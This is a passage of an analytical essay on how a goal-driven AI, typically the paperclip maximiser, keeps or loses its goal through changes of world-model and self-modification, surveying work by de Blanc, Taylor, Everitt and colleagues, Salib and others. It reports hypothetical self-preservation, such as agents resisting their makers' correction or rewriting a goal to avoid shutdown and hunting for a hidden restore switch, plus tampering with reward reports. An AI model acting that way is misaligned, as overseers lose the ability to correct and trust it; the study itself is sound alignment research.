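Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to translate a goal from an agent's old world-model to its new one. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the need for translation, because the inputs keep their form when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because builders care about what happens in the world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents it.

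His method starts with two models of the same environment, an old one and a new one. Each has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. For each action *x*, the table T₀ˣ gives the probability of each move between states in the old model, and T₁ˣ does the same for the new one. The tables A₀ and A₁ give the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same possible actions and observations.

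De Blanc next defines a mapping, φ, from new states to old ones. It must run in this direction because the old utility function is defined only on old states. For each new state, φ gives a probability for every old state that might correspond to it. De Blanc also uses a mapping from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ.

He chooses the mappings so that each model can stand in for the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, work out there what an action would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should agree about observations:

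- φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action *x*
- A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

(The products read from right to left.) De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and adds up the results. Active inference uses the same measure of difference between probability distributions. A computer starts with random mappings and adjusts them until the total stops falling. This procedure uses only the way the states behave, not their labels.

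Finally, the agent scores each new state *n* by averaging the old utilities of the states it might correspond to:

U₁(*n*) = Σ φ(*o* | *n*) × U₀(*o*),

where the sum runs over the old states *o*.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The first three columns below show the best result from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing in the third of the four old squares.

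| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still goes there, as expected. The agent that wanted the third square now goes to the fourth. This is reasonable if "third" meant "next to the right end" and wrong if it meant "two steps from the left end". In a corridor of four squares these are the same place, so the old goal gives no way to choose between the two meanings.

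The mappings between the models are also inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. If the agent moves right from the third of the five squares, it will certainly reach the fourth. But predicting this move through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 36% and the fifth about 50%. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the new middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

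De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent replaces its sensors or motors, when the two models divide time differently, and when a model is continuous. A self-improving agent would probably replace its sensors or motors, and the move from solid paperclips to fields involves a continuous model. The method also returns a translation even when what the agent wanted has no counterpart in the new model, because it always assigns each new state to some mixture of old ones.

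### The argument for delusion

If keeping the goal required keeping the old picture, every maximiser that learned physics would be either deluded or no longer a maximiser. The argument has three premises:

1. The maximiser's goal is about solid objects, because "paperclip" meant a kind of solid object in its first world-model.
2. There are no such objects, only fields.
3. An agent can pursue a goal about some kind of object only if it believes that such objects exist or that it can make them.
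4. So a maximiser that has learned physics and still pursues its goal holds a false belief against the evidence.

The third premise is too strong, because an agent needs only some chance of success to act on a goal. Arbital points out that an agent that believes only in universes of indivisible atoms would behave exactly like one that also considers quantum universes but is indifferent to what happens in them. The second agent's behavior would be very strange, but it would not require a false belief, because the agent could think it almost certain that indivisible carbon doesn't exist and still base all its actions on the remote possibility that it does.

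The usual reply is that the goal was always about things that still exist under the new physics. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude either that heat doesn't exist or that it exists and consists of this motion. The entry recommends the second response as a default. If something we value turns out to be made of parts, we should feel about those parts, in that arrangement, as we felt about the whole. In the same way, the maximiser can identify a paperclip with a certain stable pattern in the fields. The thousand paperclips in its warehouse then still exist, and it knows more about what they are.

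Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give mathematical conditions under which a concept is sure to survive a change like this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some set of observations but explain them differently. Each uses a latent variable, which is a quantity that the model includes to explain observations but that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

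- **Mediation.** Once one knows its value, the separate observations carry no further information about one another.
- **Redundancy.** Any one of the observations is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Every chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one chunk doesn't help you predict the motion in a distant one.

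Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, Bob can calculate it from any variable of his own that also meets the mediation condition. This is because each observation separately contains the information about Alice's variable, and Bob's variable must capture any information that the observations share. They also prove that Alice can be sure of a translation only if each observation alone determines her variable, since Bob might use one of the observations as his latent variable. The results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

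The number of paperclips in a box is roughly a natural variable. It can be estimated by weighing the box or by photographing the contents, and once it is known, the error in the scales is little help in predicting the blur in the photograph. The old and new physics may describe electrons differently but still predict the same scale readings and photographs. So an agent that replaced the old physics with the new would probably still be able to count its paperclips. This is good evidence against the argument for delusion, but natural variables don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't ensure that an agent will care about the translated count.

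### Borderline cases

Even a good translation of the goal leaves some cases open. Arbital gives the example of a diamond maximiser that discovers neutrons and must then decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. The entry compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters to us. We could know everything about its brain and still have to decide.

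An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will be drawn to borderline cases, which would hardly matter for most purposes. A tonne of steel makes a million paperclips if the smallest thing that counts as one weighs a gram, and ten million if it weighs a tenth of a gram, so the agent will build quite different factories depending on which rule it uses. It can't choose by asking which rule would produce more paperclips, because the answer depends on the rule. It has to adopt one, which makes its goal more precise. Neither choice requires a false belief, but two copies of the same maximiser might choose differently.

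An agent can also unsettle its goal by changing the world. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this happens to the values that developers give language models. When millions of people write with AI, whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question, and honesty involves something it didn't when the developers trained the model. The paper holds that the concept of honesty itself changes, though one could reply that only its demands do. A similar question arises if the paperclip maximiser burns all the world's paper to fuel its furnaces. A bent wire would still be a paperclip if its shape makes it one, but perhaps not if its use does.

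These difficulties may be smaller for an agent that learned its concepts than for one whose programmers wrote them in. A commenter on Arbital's entry argues that an AI could relearn a word's meaning under the new physics by the same process it first learned it, and that its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter thinks the trouble comes mostly from the toy example, where people are tempted to define diamond by hand. This is plausible for ordinary objects. A learned concept of a paperclip wouldn't usually depend on a theory of matter, just as a child can recognise a paperclip without knowing any physics.

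### Goals with no best translation

An agent may learn that a concept in its goal refers to nothing real. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a hypothetical AI whose makers tell it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls don't exist. It might decide to care about consciousness instead, or moral character, or the survival of people's memories. Each matches part of what the soul was supposed to be, and the discovery gives the AI no reason to prefer one over the others.

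A goal can depend on a concept that physics later drops, such as absolute simultaneity. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist at the same moment. It has one factory on Earth and another four light-years away, and each produces 1,000 paperclips that last a single day. As measured from Earth, both batches exist on the same day, so the total reaches 2,000. As measured by someone travelling between the factories at 1% of the speed of light, the batches exist about two weeks apart, so the total never exceeds 1,000. Under relativity, neither measurement is more correct than the other. The agent could decide to use clocks at rest relative to Earth, but nothing in its original goal specifies that choice. If it understood all this and still insisted that Earth's "now" was the only real one, its goal would rest on a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

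Sometimes a goal has two good translations. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hartry Field's argument that "mass", as Newton's followers used it, referred partly to proper mass, which doesn't depend on an object's speed, and partly to relativistic mass, which does. Field thought there was no fact about which one they meant. At everyday speeds the difference is too small to notice. But an agent whose goal was as much mass as possible could either collect more steel or, if relativistic mass is what counts, accelerate the steel it had, since relativistic mass doubles at about 87% of the speed of light. Some philosophers of physics reply that proper mass is the better candidate, because it is a property of the object itself. An agent could accept this as physics and still be unsure which quantity it had wanted.

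In cases like these, the agent may let its goal change, and this need not be a mistake. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives an example in *Science-informed normativity* (2022). An egoist who cares only about their own pleasure comes to accept Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. "My future self" no longer refers to one person, so a reasonable egoist will begin to care somewhat about people who are partly them. Someone who cares equally about everyone's pleasure has little to revise, and the same is true of the paperclip maximiser.

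Arbital adds that people can sometimes return to what they cared about before they adopted a false theory. Suppose people who loved warmth came to believe that it was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that they valued the fluid. When science shows that there is no such fluid, they can return to their feelings about warmth instead of looking for the nearest substitute, which might be electricity. A maximiser whose programmers wrote its utility function by hand may have nothing like these feelings to return to.

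An agent can also drop the value. Arbital grants that an agent that no longer values warmth and one that values the motion of particles are both consistent, and that neither would want to become the other. So a confused agent can't use consistency to decide which to become. What it does depends on how it is built, and it can do any of these things without believing in souls or caloric.

### Tegmark's doubt about final goals

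Tegmark suspects the problem extends well beyond souls. Winning at chess is a well-defined goal because the game ends and its rules are fixed. A final goal for a superintelligence would have to cover the whole future of the universe. Quantum effects aside, he says, a well-defined goal of this kind would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But time may not end, and an arrangement reached earlier usually wouldn't last. Words such as "happy" and "meaningful" come from human evolution, and a superintelligence might not be able to define them rigorously. Most possible arrangements of particles contain no stars, planets or people, and we have no experience that would help us rank them.

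Tegmark concludes that only goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or arrangements of particles, are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. He doubts that any such goal would be good for people.

His argument is much weaker against a paperclip goal than against a goal of human happiness. He thinks one could probably define some goals in terms of particles, such as the fraction of the universe's matter that takes the form of a given organism, like the bacterium *E. coli*. If we can define a bacterium well enough in physical terms, we should be able to define a bent piece of wire. A goal also doesn't need to specify a final arrangement of matter. Yudkowsky's maximiser adds up the seconds that each paperclip lasts, so it can prefer a larger total without waiting for the end of time, although an infinite future would bring back the problem of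 infinite totals.

The guarantee for physical quantities is also weaker than it sounds, because physical theories may change. A goal stated in terms of indivisible atoms would have seemed rigorous in 1900. An everyday concept such as "paperclip" may even be safer, since any new theory would still have to account for paperclips.

### Gillis on science and drifting values

The anarchist writer William Gillis uses ontological crises to argue against the orthogonality thesis in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016). Gillis argues that people get through such crises as well as they do because they have no single, fixed utility function. A person considers the new idea separately when tired, when alert, and from the remembered viewpoints of other people, and the results later merge. This makes people resilient, but it also lets their values drift.

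If minds of this kind are the only ones that can survive ontological crises, then any AI capable of pioneering science must be open to changing its values. A maximiser rigid enough to keep its paperclip goal couldn't do the radical research it would need to understand people or exploit unexpected discoveries, so people would have a good chance of noticing and destroying it. A maximiser that could do the research would drift to some other goal, possibly a very alien one, before it became dangerous. Gillis accepts that this argument doesn't rule out many other kinds of dangerous AI.

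If Gillis is right, a paperclip maximiser that knows all the facts is impossible in practice, because a rigid maximiser would stay ignorant and a scientific one would stop being a maximiser. Neither outcome depends on the maximiser being deluded. But the argument assumes that no other kind of mind could keep its goal while its picture of the world changes, and the evidence for that comes from human beings. De Blanc's agent is a tiny counterexample, because it replaces its model of the corridor and keeps its goal of standing at the right end.

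An agent can also use a new theory without redescribing everything in that theory's terms. According to Arbital, a realistic diamond maximiser would probably think about wings when designing aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could use quantum mechanics to design better steel and still count paperclips by the box.

### The obliqueness thesis

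The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues more generally that goals don't stay fixed while knowledge grows. Her obliqueness thesis holds that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge with more thought and values that stay the same. Some parts of an agent change as it becomes more intelligent, but they don't converge to the same result in every agent. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes. Taylor rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent with an odd goal needs no complication beyond what the goal itself demands. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases.

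One of her arguments, from ontological change, is that intelligence and goals are correlated because agents state their goals in terms of an ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to have different ontologies. She suggests that paperclips seem a natural thing to care about at roughly the human level of intelligence and less natural above it.

Another argument is that a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values, so that it still acts the same way. Suppose two agents are deciding whether to switch to a new kind of wire. If it works, they will get 3,000 paperclips, and if it fails, they will get none. The old wire gives 1,000 either way.

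| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the new wire works | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Utility of a paperclip if the new wire works | 1 | 1/2 |
| Utility of a paperclip if it doesn't | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the new wire | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Expected utility of the old wire | 1,000 | 667 |

The second agent is more confident that the new wire works, but cares half as much about paperclips in a world where it does. Each of its totals is two-thirds of the first agent's, so the two always make the same choices. They will keep doing so whatever evidence comes in, if both revise their probabilities correctly. Taylor argues that more thought probably changes values, because it changes beliefs, and beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way.

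The example shows that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't determine where its beliefs end and its values begin. The second agent might have a badly mistaken probability and an odd utility function that exactly cancels out the mistake. The division can still be real, because an agent can store its beliefs and values separately, as the simple maximiser does. Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of her others.

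Taylor puts more weight on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a market in which many programs bet on the statements. Two such systems may end up with different probabilities for a statement that no proof can settle, however long they think. But neither system's probability is fixed from the start, because each keeps revising it to fit its other opinions. If an agent reasoned this way about what counted as a paperclip, its goal might change as it thought, even without any new observation. Taylor regards logical induction as among the best available models of reasoning with limited computing power, which all real agents have to do.

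One reader objected that the weak form of the orthogonality thesis survives, because an agent of any intelligence should be able to have any coherent utility function stated in an ontology close to reality. Taylor largely allows for this. She says in the same discussion that agents like the paperclip maximiser seem possible and coherent, though she sees some unknowns, such as how the distant parts of a very large one would coordinate. Her thesis therefore gives little support to the claim that every maximiser *must* be deluded.

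Another reader objected that Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory general method for translating values is weak evidence that none exists. Taylor answered that an ideal translation would preserve all the structure of the old ontology and only add detail, whereas real changes in physics have forced people to distort the old picture to fit the new one. One could measure the distortion and minimize it, but the choice of measure would itself be a preference, which rationality doesn't determine. De Blanc's sum of divergences is one such measure. Taylor's answer seems right where good measures disagree, as with the third square of the corridor, but matters less where nearly any sensible measure gives the same result, as with the right-hand end.

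Another complaint was that calling the angle oblique means little unless someone can say how large it is. Taylor roughly guessed that intelligence and values are three degrees from being parallel, though she admitted it was unclear what that number meant. One reader guessed 60 degrees. At three degrees, almost any goal would change substantially as the agent learned, while at 60 much of the goal might survive.

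In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace takes Taylor's view further and argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself, partly because a maximiser must keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory, which takes effort. But lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible and could do the translating. The essay also says its position would be weakened if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.

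## Whether a self-improving agent would keep its goal

New knowledge can unsettle an agent's goal without the agent intending it. A self-improving agent could also change its goal on purpose, since if it can rewrite its planning software, it can probably rewrite its utility function too. If Hiveism and Claude are right that an agent can keep its goal only by shielding it from scrutiny, a paperclip maximiser that keeps its goal through many rounds of self-improvement must be hiding something from itself. The standard argument in the field, however, is that an agent that understands its situation clearly has good reason to keep its goal.

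### The argument for goal preservation

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a self-improving agent would tend to protect its present final goal from change, and Bostrom took up the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent deciding whether to change its goal can only compare the two futures by its present goal. Suppose the paperclip maximiser could rewrite itself to want staples. It predicts a million paperclips if it stays as it is and a few thousand if it changes, so it declines. The rewritten agent would be satisfied with its staples, but that satisfaction would add no paperclips. Protecting its present goal, known as goal preservation, is therefore an instrumental goal for the agent, like getting steel.

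Keeping its final goal is only an instrumental goal for an agent, so the agent would change its final goal if doing so served that goal better. Bostrom allows four exceptions. Other agents may be able to see what an agent wants and treat it better if it wants something else. They may also simply prefer it to have certain goals, and reward it for adopting them. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. And part of a goal may not be worth the storage space it takes up. For example, an agent might want one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the conjecture is proved or disproved, the agent can delete the part that no longer applies.

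### Three ways of judging a new goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will use at the next step, which may be the one it already has. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. The agent maximises the expected value of

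*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …,

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the utilities of successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If every step is worth 1, the total is 1/(1 − γ).

The formula leaves open which utility function scores the future and who will choose the agent's later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as though its present policy (its rule for picking actions) would still determine its actions after any self-modification. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its modified self will choose its later actions.

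Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that scores every situation as 1, by typing a certain command instead of a move. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.6 a step while it is trying to win. If it stopped caring about its moves, it would average only 0.1 by its original utility function.

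| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the chess goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. A hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to the constant utility function. An ignorant agent expects the same total utility however it modifies itself, so it may wreck itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by that function in the situations it actually reaches.

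To prove this last result, suppose the agent acts optimally and considers a new policy that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, the new policy has a strictly lower expected total utility than one that always acts well, so the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The utility function doesn't need to penalise self-modification, so the agent can make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to run faster. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function. "Harmless" here refers to the effect on the original goal, not on people.

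Of the three agents, only the ignorant one must be wrong about its own future. It expects to keep playing good chess after giving itself a reason not to try. The hedonistic agent may know that it will stop winning but not count this as a loss. The realistic agent predicts its own future accurately and therefore keeps its goal. In this model, an agent needs self-knowledge to preserve its goal, whereas Hiveism and Claude thought it would need a blind spot.

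The model assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the state of the board. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent will resist its makers if they try to correct a badly chosen goal, and that it may rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility by its current estimates. The agent could then get stuck with a wrong world-model. It would have kept its goal, but its errors would come from ignorance rather than delusion.

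### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents don't always find the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the same model but allowed four kinds of imperfection, each with its own limit. An agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, or its utilities, beliefs or discount rate may be slightly wrong. They worked out how much each kind of agent could lose in the worst case.

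Only the first imperfection gets worse with time. If the agent tolerates choices that fall short of the best by up to ε, then at step *t* it may have lost as much as ε/γ^(*t*−1) of the value still available, up to all of it. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, and the full 10 by step 67. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Damage 50 steps away counts today for only about half a per cent of its eventual size, so an agent that tolerates small losses may build into itself a flaw that later does the full damage.

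An agent with slightly false beliefs chooses the action that seems best given those beliefs, and refuses any change to itself that seems bad. The ability to modify itself therefore doesn't increase the most it can lose. The same is true of agents with slightly wrong utilities or discount rates. These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would lose that much. But they do show that one can't tell whether an agent is deluded by checking whether it has kept its goal, because an agent with accurate beliefs can lose its goal through careless choices, and one with false beliefs can keep its goal indefinitely.

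### Whether reflection would dislodge the goal

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) think a superintelligent maximiser would reason about its goal and abandon it. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has, from general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics. A machine that surpassed people at everything would surpass them at ethics too, so it would realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and change its goal.

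Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a machine whose goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they never suppose that it could work out that killing everyone is bad in itself, or that it is better to keep promises. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

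Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought does not mean being able to conclude that it is true. The Go machine can consider anything that people can. But intelligence also makes false conclusions harder to reach, so nobody expects a superintelligence to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and the machine will see this. If "bad" means something else, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

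The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, not simply making paperclips. He admits that this is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. They might not be if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and obey.

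Müller and Cannon's argument depends on there being such truths, even more than Häggström's reply depends on there being none. If there are none, a maximiser that reflects and keeps its goal hasn't denied anything true. Häggström suggests that people are the confused ones, because they try out one goal after another partly because they can't see clearly what they want, while the maximiser knows what it wants. He says the closest human equivalent is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy the next dose. The comparison is imperfect, because many addicts wish they wanted something else and the maximiser doesn't.

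In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. The argument for goal preservation doesn't rule this out, because it applies to changes that an agent considers in advance, not to changes that happen as it learns. But the effect depends on the goal, and a new theory of the world would change little about a goal defined by the number of paperclips.

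### Agents that have to discover their goals

The chess agent's utility function is a piece of code. An agent built on a language model can't look up its goals this way, because whatever it wants is spread across billions of trained numbers. It also has to reason about goals constantly, since a long task involves working out what each step is for. It might reason that it is fixing a line of code because the program needs it, and that the program matters because a user requested it. If it then asks why it follows users' requests, it might conclude that it had been wrong about its top-level goal. Some alignment researchers therefore worry that a model that behaves well before such reflection might behave quite differently afterwards.

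This would look like a change of goal, but it could also be the agent correcting a false belief about what it wanted. Reflection doesn't always change what someone wants. People can ask themselves whether they want to be thirsty and still be thirsty. Training both encourages and discourages this kind of reflection, because it rewards models for thinking hard about subgoals but gives them no reward if they abandon the task. Once an agent had decided what mattered most to it, it would have the usual reason to stop later versions of itself from reconsidering.

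Yudkowsky and Soares mention a plan to exploit errors of this kind in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The plan's supporters hope to convince an AI, falsely, that it wants a wonderful future, so that it will rebuild itself to fit the belief. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to rebuild itself would probably be clever enough to notice the trick.

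### Why an agent repairs its beliefs and not its goal

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a self-improving AI to correct its mistaken beliefs but keep its goal. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another page of the supplement, they compare an AI that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments with one that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The first AI has a reason to fix its predictions, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. The second AI examines its goal, sees correctly that having it leads to giant cheesecakes, and finds nothing to fix. Asking why such a clever AI is trapped in such a silly preference is like asking why people are trapped in loving their families.

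They expect an AI to revise itself considerably, including its goals, before it settles down, guided by the preferences it has at the time. An AI that began with something like curiosity might replace that impulse with a calculation of how much new information is worth. Small early differences could therefore lead to very different final goals.

The contrast between beliefs and goals does not hold for a goal that depends on a belief, such as getting souls into heaven. An AI also has no reason to fix every false belief. A paperclip maximiser can leave an error alone if fixing it would result in fewer paperclips overall.

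These arguments describe what an agent with a fixed goal would do, but they don't explain why training would produce such an agent. People became far more capable than other apes without planning everything around one fixed goal. They apply the same skills to many goals, and their final goals change over a lifetime, often with their approval. An AI might be as capable as people are and as open to persuasion.

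One reply is that unstable goals tend to become stable. Suppose an agent wants paperclips on weekdays and staples at weekends. Every Friday it locks up its wire, and every Saturday it breaks the lock and melts down the paperclips. Both sides of the agent would do better if they agreed on a fixed mixture, and either would do better still if it could get rid of the other. It is reasonable to guess that agents that can rewrite themselves would settle on a stable goal, but nobody has proved that they must. If fixed goals turn out to be rare, few AIs will resemble the paperclip maximiser, but their rarity would not mean that those few are deluded.

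### Changing a goal in order to serve it

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a paperclip maximiser that does change its goal. It has reached human-level intelligence, and its programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires, and makes its code easier to read so they can verify the change.

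A paperclip maximiser might calculate that if it keeps its goal, it has a 10% chance of surviving to make a million paperclips, or 100,000 on average. If it changes its goal, it has a 90% chance of surviving to make 400,000, or 360,000 on average. Changing therefore serves the original goal better. Later the AI becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for a hidden switch that would restore the old goal, since its earlier self might have planted one and falsified its memories.

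Miller and colleagues say that an agent would usually change its own goal only under three conditions. It must expect the change to serve its old utility function better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal. An agent far stronger than all others has no such reason to change. Among agents of equal strength, competition might reduce the original goal to a small part of what each one wants.

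This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it modifies itself. In the story they do, because the programmers respond to the modification. The change doesn't require a false belief either, since the maximiser knows what it is giving up and why.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving AI systems a further goal about how their goals may change. One version requires each change to be smaller than the last:

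*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*)).

Here *G*(*t*) is the system's set of goals at time *t*, *N* is a fixed interval, *d* measures how different two sets of goals are, and *c* is less than 1. If *c* is one half and the first change has size 1, all later changes add up to less than 1. In practice, Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the goals fluctuating slightly. Another version, which he calls moderated goal evolution, lets the goals keep changing but limits how fast they change.

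Limiting how fast an agent's goals change doesn't by itself limit how much they can change in total. If an agent may shift 1% of its concern from paperclips to staples in each period, it could care only about staples after 100 periods. Goertzel offers sketches rather than full proofs, and says the scheme could fail if the further goal has too little influence, if rare events cause large jumps, or if the system finds ways around it. He also argues that some versions would require a system to understand itself well, because it has to predict how each modification would affect its goals. If so, an agent that controls changes to its goals would again need self-knowledge rather than a blind spot.

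### Whether an AI should fear its successor

Everitt and colleagues' agent chooses its next utility function directly. An AI that had to train a successor would have much less control over the successor's goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such an AI should fear its successor for the same reasons that people fear AI. Whether people or a machine build it, a capable system can have almost any goal, it will seek resources and survival whatever its goal is, and it is hard to train it to have exactly the intended goal.

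In Salib's simplest case, a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger AI starts dismantling its maker's hardware. Copying the original objective into the stronger AI may not help, because the two become rivals if the objective credits each system only for the paperclips it makes itself.

Even a shared objective may produce different goals, because a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites an experiment that rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, and the AI learned to collect every key. When it was given twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all, though half were useless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. Its successor might find that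 casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips but fail at the first AI's real goal of bending metal.

Salib thinks AIs will learn to recognise this danger before they learn to improve themselves, and that solving it will be harder than recognising it or self-improving. He therefore predicts that AIs with roughly human abilities will prefer to stop improving themselves until they can make successors that share their goals.

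An AI can choose to improve itself without having a false belief about its successor. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 1,000 paperclips as it is. A successor that shares its goal would make 5,000, and one that doesn't would make none. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares the goal, the expected result of improvement is 5,000*p* paperclips, so the maximiser should go ahead whenever *p* is above 20%. At 30% it goes ahead even though it thinks the successor probably won't share its goal. If its makers are about to replace it, so that it can expect to make only 100 paperclips by staying as it is, any probability above 2% is enough.

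The maximiser is mistaken if it puts *p* at 30% when the evidence supports only 10%. It is deluded if it has seen results like those of the key experiment and keeps explaining them away. An AI can also be mistaken about its own goal. If it believes it wants paperclips but actually values bending metal, it may approve a successor that it would reject if it understood its goal.

Other objections are that an AI could improve itself with less risk to its goal. Some improvements, such as faster hardware or more memory, don't require training a new mind. Salib accepts that better hardware carries less risk, though he thinks a mind running many times faster might develop new goals. An AI could also make temporary copies of itself, or improve in small steps and keep backups. Backups help only if something other than the new version can restore the old one, because a version with a changed goal would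 try to keep it.

A paperclip maximiser also has less to fear from a successor than most agents do, because its goal doesn't mention itself, so a successor with the same goal wouldn't be a rival. Salib replies that trained systems will probably have goals about their own actions, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. This is a good point about AIs that learn their goals from rewards, but it doesn't apply to the maximiser as Yudkowsky defined it. That maximiser would still have to establish that its successor wants paperclips, and even a proof of this would help only if the maximiser could trust its own reasoning.

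## Whether an agent can trust its own reasoning and that of its successors

A maximiser that builds a successor has to rely on the successor's future conclusions, just as it relies on its own. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit how far any reasoner can do this. Claude and Hiveism also draw on this part of logic to argue that no fixed goal can last.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

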